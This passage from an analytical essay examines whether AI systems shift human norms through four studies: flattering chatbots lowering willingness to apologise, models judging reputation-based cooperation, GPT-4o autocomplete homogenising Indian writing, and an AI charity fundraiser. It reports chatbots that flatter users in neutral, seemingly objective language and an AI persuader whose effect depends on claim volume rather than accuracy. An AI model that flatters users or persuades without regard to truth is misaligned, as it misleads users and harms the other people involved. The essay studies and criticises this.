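The causal baseline also depends on whom people would have asked instead. Suppose that a woman would otherwise have asked her sister, and that a sister's flattery has the same effect as a chatbot's, as the second experiment suggests. If her sister always takes her side, the flattering chatbot makes no difference. If her sister is candid half the time, the woman's expected willingness to repair would have been about 4.65, and the chatbot lowers it by a quarter of a point. Reddit readers are strangers, so their verdicts are a poor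 guide to what a sister would say.

Whatever its size, the effect is probably a result of selection rather than drift. The models share a tendency to flatter, and participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Companies that train models on users' ratings therefore have a reason to keep the flattery.

Becoming less willing to apologise is clearly a change for the worse if the person was at fault. In the imagined quarrels, the person was at fault if the Reddit readers judged correctly. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have had good reason to stop apologising, as a man might if he had spent years saying sorry to a bullying brother.

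The verdict also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Compared with a candid chatbot, which is feasible to build, the flattering one leaves wronged people with fewer apologies. But the flattering chatbot in the live experiment approved of users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so a company could say that its customers would have got the same flattery from a rival.

People have a stronger complaint about how they changed. They had asked for an outside view and believed they were getting one. According to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*, participants rated the flattering and candid chatbots as equally objective. The researchers attributed this partly to the flattering chatbot's style, since it seldom told people outright that they were right and instead supported them in neutral, academic language. Bias would be hard to dispute when it sounds like analysis. Telling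 people that a machine had written the reply didn't help either, so an "AI" label would probably not restore their self-determination.

The other person in the quarrel, who may never have used a chatbot, loses the most. An exploratory analysis by Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. The user may also lose if she wanted to keep the friendship.

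None of this is yet a norm shift. Participants reported their intentions straight after one exchange, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The norm would weaken if enough people waited for apologies that never came and then stopped expecting them. That is plausible, but showing it would take a survey of expectations over several years.

### Refusing to help a cheat

Carl borrows money from his neighbours and never repays it. He asks Ruth for a loan and she refuses. Whether the other neighbours should think less of her is a question about a norm, and the answer affects how much people help each other. People are more willing to help someone who has earned a good reputation by helping others, which researchers call indirect reciprocity.

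In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge such cases, using 43,200 prompts that combined different names, situations and wordings. Each prompt gave the recipient a good or bad reputation and described someone helping or refusing to help. The model had to call the potential helper "good" or "bad". Nearly all the models agreed that it is good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse, but they disagreed about people like Carl.

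Pires and colleagues compared the models' answers with four norms from earlier research, and simulated a population following each norm. 100 agents meet in pairs, and one can give up 1 point so that the other gains 5. An agent may help everybody, nobody, or only those with a good reputation. Agents tend to copy whichever strategy earns more points. They all judge by the same norm and, at first, share the same opinion of each agent.

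| Norm | If Ruth helps Carl, she is | If Ruth refuses, she is | How often agents help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | about 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | about 75% |
| Image scoring | good | bad | about 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | about 24% |

Shunning does worst because anyone who meets a person with a bad reputation gets one too, so bad reputations spread. Under image scoring, Ruth damages her own reputation if she refuses to lend to Carl, even though he is a cheat.

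Most models gave answers between image scoring and simple standing, and newer and larger versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

The ranking changes when people form their own opinions and don't share them. Suppose Ruth thinks Carl is a cheat, but her neighbour Iris thinks he is honest. Under stern judging, Ruth refuses to help him and believes she has done the right thing, while Iris thinks worse of her for refusing to help a good man. Other neighbours then disagree about Ruth, and the disagreement spreads. With private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B's norm produced almost no cooperation. Image scoring still produced a moderate amount, because under it people judge Ruth only by whether she helped, whatever they think of Carl.

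This study can't show that AI has changed how people judge each other, because it had no human participants. The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and adopts its verdict. It is more useful for showing how our judgment of a norm shift can depend on the norm being replaced. Suppose people share their opinions and a popular chatbot leads them to adopt simple standing. If they used image scoring before, the rate of helping rises from 51 to 75 per cent. If they used stern judging, it falls from 96 to 75 per cent. Pires and colleagues didn't measure which norm people use now, so we can't tell from their results whether helping would rise or fall.

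If people followed chatbots on this question, the general movement towards simple standing would be selection, but part of the change could be drift. Two versions from the same company can judge quite differently, as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. People who all relied on one company's chatbot might therefore change their norm whenever the company released a new version, like the learners in the earlier model who copied one unpredictable source.

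A norm can be better for reasons other than increasing cooperation. Under stern judging, a woman who gives a meal to a man with a bad name loses her own good name. Someone who admires mercy could prefer simple standing even if it led people to help each other less often. Nearly all the models judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested. A stern norm would harm people with undeserved bad reputations and anyone who helped them.

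A developer might try to fix this by telling the model to promote cooperation. When Pires and colleagues gave several models that instruction, all of them moved towards image scoring. That shift would help in a society where opinions are private, but where everyone shares the same opinions, image scoring supports less cooperation than simple standing, so the instruction could reduce cooperation.

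### Describing Diwali

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Each participant wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and the fourth was an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Participants were randomly assigned to write alone or with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o.

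The suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. A program trained to tell the two groups apart was right 90.6 per cent of the time for unaided texts and 83.5 per cent for assisted ones. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Always guessing "Indian" for assisted texts would have been right 55 per cent of the time, because more Indians than Americans had suggestions.

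The researchers compared assisted texts from one country with unaided texts from the other to see which group's writing had moved towards the other's. Suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to that of unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing closer to that of unaided Indians by 0.12. Both effects are small. The very low p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the similarity scores come from thousands of pairs of texts by only 118 people, with each text appearing in many pairs.

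The Indians may have moved further partly because they used more of the suggestions, which supplied 53 per cent of their text and 42 per cent of the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues treat this heavier reliance as part of the finding, since it is one way a tool can affect some groups more than others. They also checked whether GPT-4o had merely corrected the Indians' grammar. Errors fell by a similar amount in both groups, and the fall was statistically significant only for the Americans.

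One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps, along with fireworks, but much of the rest was about family gatherings, gifts and warmth, and could have described Christmas. Writers without suggestions explained how they cooked biryani in the Malabar style and what they ate with it, while those with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices".

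People's choice of topics changed less clearly. The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas, but Indians chose Christmas at almost the same rate with suggestions (5 of 36) as without them (3 of 24). Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food and none without them did, but these numbers are too small to show a change of taste.

Since participants were randomly assigned to get suggestions or not, we can be fairly confident that GPT-4o caused the difference in the texts. The difference wasn't drift, because the suggestions leaned towards Western examples from the start. But the experiment can't show a lasting change in how Indians write. Unlike the players in the "mug" and "cup" game, who later described new pictures, participants didn't write anything afterwards without suggestions. Nobody asked them how they expected other Indians to write, either.

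Whether the new style is worse depends on what the text is for. A reader who wants to learn about Diwali loses something when the goddess disappears. A participant writing for a two-dollar payment may have been glad to finish sooner, and the suggestions cut the Indian participants' average time per text by 35 per cent. An American manager might prefer a brisk email, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that a direct, informal tone could cause trouble with a superior who expects formal language as a sign of respect.

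How much Indians lost also depends on the baseline. Their texts lost some of their distinctiveness compared with writing without autocomplete, but may have lost none compared with using a rival's autocomplete, since earlier research has found a Western bias in many models. The loss was avoidable by the standard of a better design that Agarwal and colleagues propose, in which the tool asks for samples of the user's own writing and adapts to them.

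Participants were free to ignore the suggestions and accepted only about 12 per cent of those they saw, so they had more control than Elsa had in her cult. But the suggestions appeared mid-sentence, when a writer is thinking about the next few words and has little reason to ask whose festival she is describing. If employers and teachers came to expect the assisted style, Indians who kept writing in the old one would lose out, though for now this is only a possibility.

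### Raising money for Save the Children

The other three cases look like possible losses, but a chatbot that persuades people to give more to children in need might be improving a moral norm. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI fundraiser with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023.

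In the experiment, 2,888 participants each had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser, or a chatbot that talked about something unrelated. The researchers had instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Participants then received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it.

Those who had talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more on average than those in the unrelated conversation, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 pence (95 per cent confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

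About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and the same choice. This time they detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The AI group gave 1.4 pence more than the canvassers' group, but the confidence interval runs from 2.2 pence less to 5 pence more. A small lasting effect is possible, but a gap close to the original 14.7 pence is very unlikely.

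If the conversations had taught people that they ought to give more, there should have been some effect on the second decision. The study didn't measure what participants expected of other people, so it couldn't have detected a shared norm directly. But on this evidence, the AI obtained a donation without changing how people give, which is better described as more effective persuasion than as a better norm.

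It is harder to say whether the persuasion was also pressure. A true account of what a pound can do for a child is a good reason to donate, and participants were free to keep their money. But they rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including moving people from smaller commitments to larger ones and making them anticipate regret. These ratings don't prove that the AI used the techniques, because people who have just been convinced may rate everything about a conversation highly.

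The same research gives another reason for doubt. In its experiments on political opinions, the AI beat even champion debaters, apparently because it could make far more claims in the same time. When the researchers restricted it to messages of human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell which speakers were making things up. Persuasion that works about as well with false claims as with true ones isn't a reliable way of giving people reasons. The same was true of human persuaders, so the AI seems to have had more of an advantage that people already use on each other.

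Participants also did not know whether they were talking to a person. Outside an experiment, a charity that hid this would be withholding something many donors would want to know. It would have little excuse, because a chatbot that identified itself as an AI might raise as much money. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

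If an AI fundraiser did make people permanently more generous, we would still need to ask where the money came from. A donor who gives 21 pence more to Save the Children might give 21 pence less to a food bank. If every charity used such a system, donations might go to the charities with the most persuasive chatbot, whether or not they did the most good. Hackenburg and colleagues warn more generally that those who can afford the best systems could gain influence, though they add that cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with large ones. They stress that the benefits depend on what AI persuasion replaces, so the choice of baseline matters here too.

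The donors lose a few pence, and canvassers may lose work if charities stop hiring them. The children gain, which weakens a complaint about being persuaded, as it did for the parents who slapped their children. But that gain doesn't excuse hiding the use of a chatbot if an openly labelled one would have raised as much.

### The four cases side by side

In the table below, "holds" means that a verdict stays the same under every evaluative baseline. "Flips" means that it reverses, or that the difference disappears, under at least one. Only the verdicts about better norms and about who loses have a mark, because the other answers don't depend on a baseline.

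| Question | Apologies | Bad reputations | Indian writers | Donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI the cause? | Yes, for flattering replies against candid ones; unknown for AI against a friend's advice | Unknown, since the study had no human participants | Yes, for the texts written with suggestions | Yes, for the first donation |
| Is it drift? | No; users prefer flattery, so it is selection | It could be partly drift, if people followed each new version | No; the suggestions lean towards Western examples | No; the AI had instructions to raise donations |
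| Which baseline did the study use? | A candid reply | Other norms in a simulation | Writing without AI | An unrelated conversation, and human canvassers |
| Is the new norm better? | Worse than with a candid chatbot if the user was at fault, but no different from an equally flattering rival (flips) | Better or worse for cooperation, depending on the norm people hold now (flips) | Less distinctive than unaided writing, but perhaps no less so than with a rival's tool (flips) | No sign of a better norm, because no later effect was detectable (holds) |
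| How did people change? | Through advice that seemed objective | No data; the simulation assumes that they defer completely | Through suggestions inside their own sentences | Through arguments from a partner who might have been human |
| Who loses? | The other person in the quarrel, unless a rival would have flattered the user as much (flips) | People with bad reputations and those who help them, unless the old norm was harsher (flips) | Readers who want the detail, unless a rival's tool would also have removed it (flips) | Donors, by a few pence, unless an openly labelled chatbot would have raised as much (flips) |
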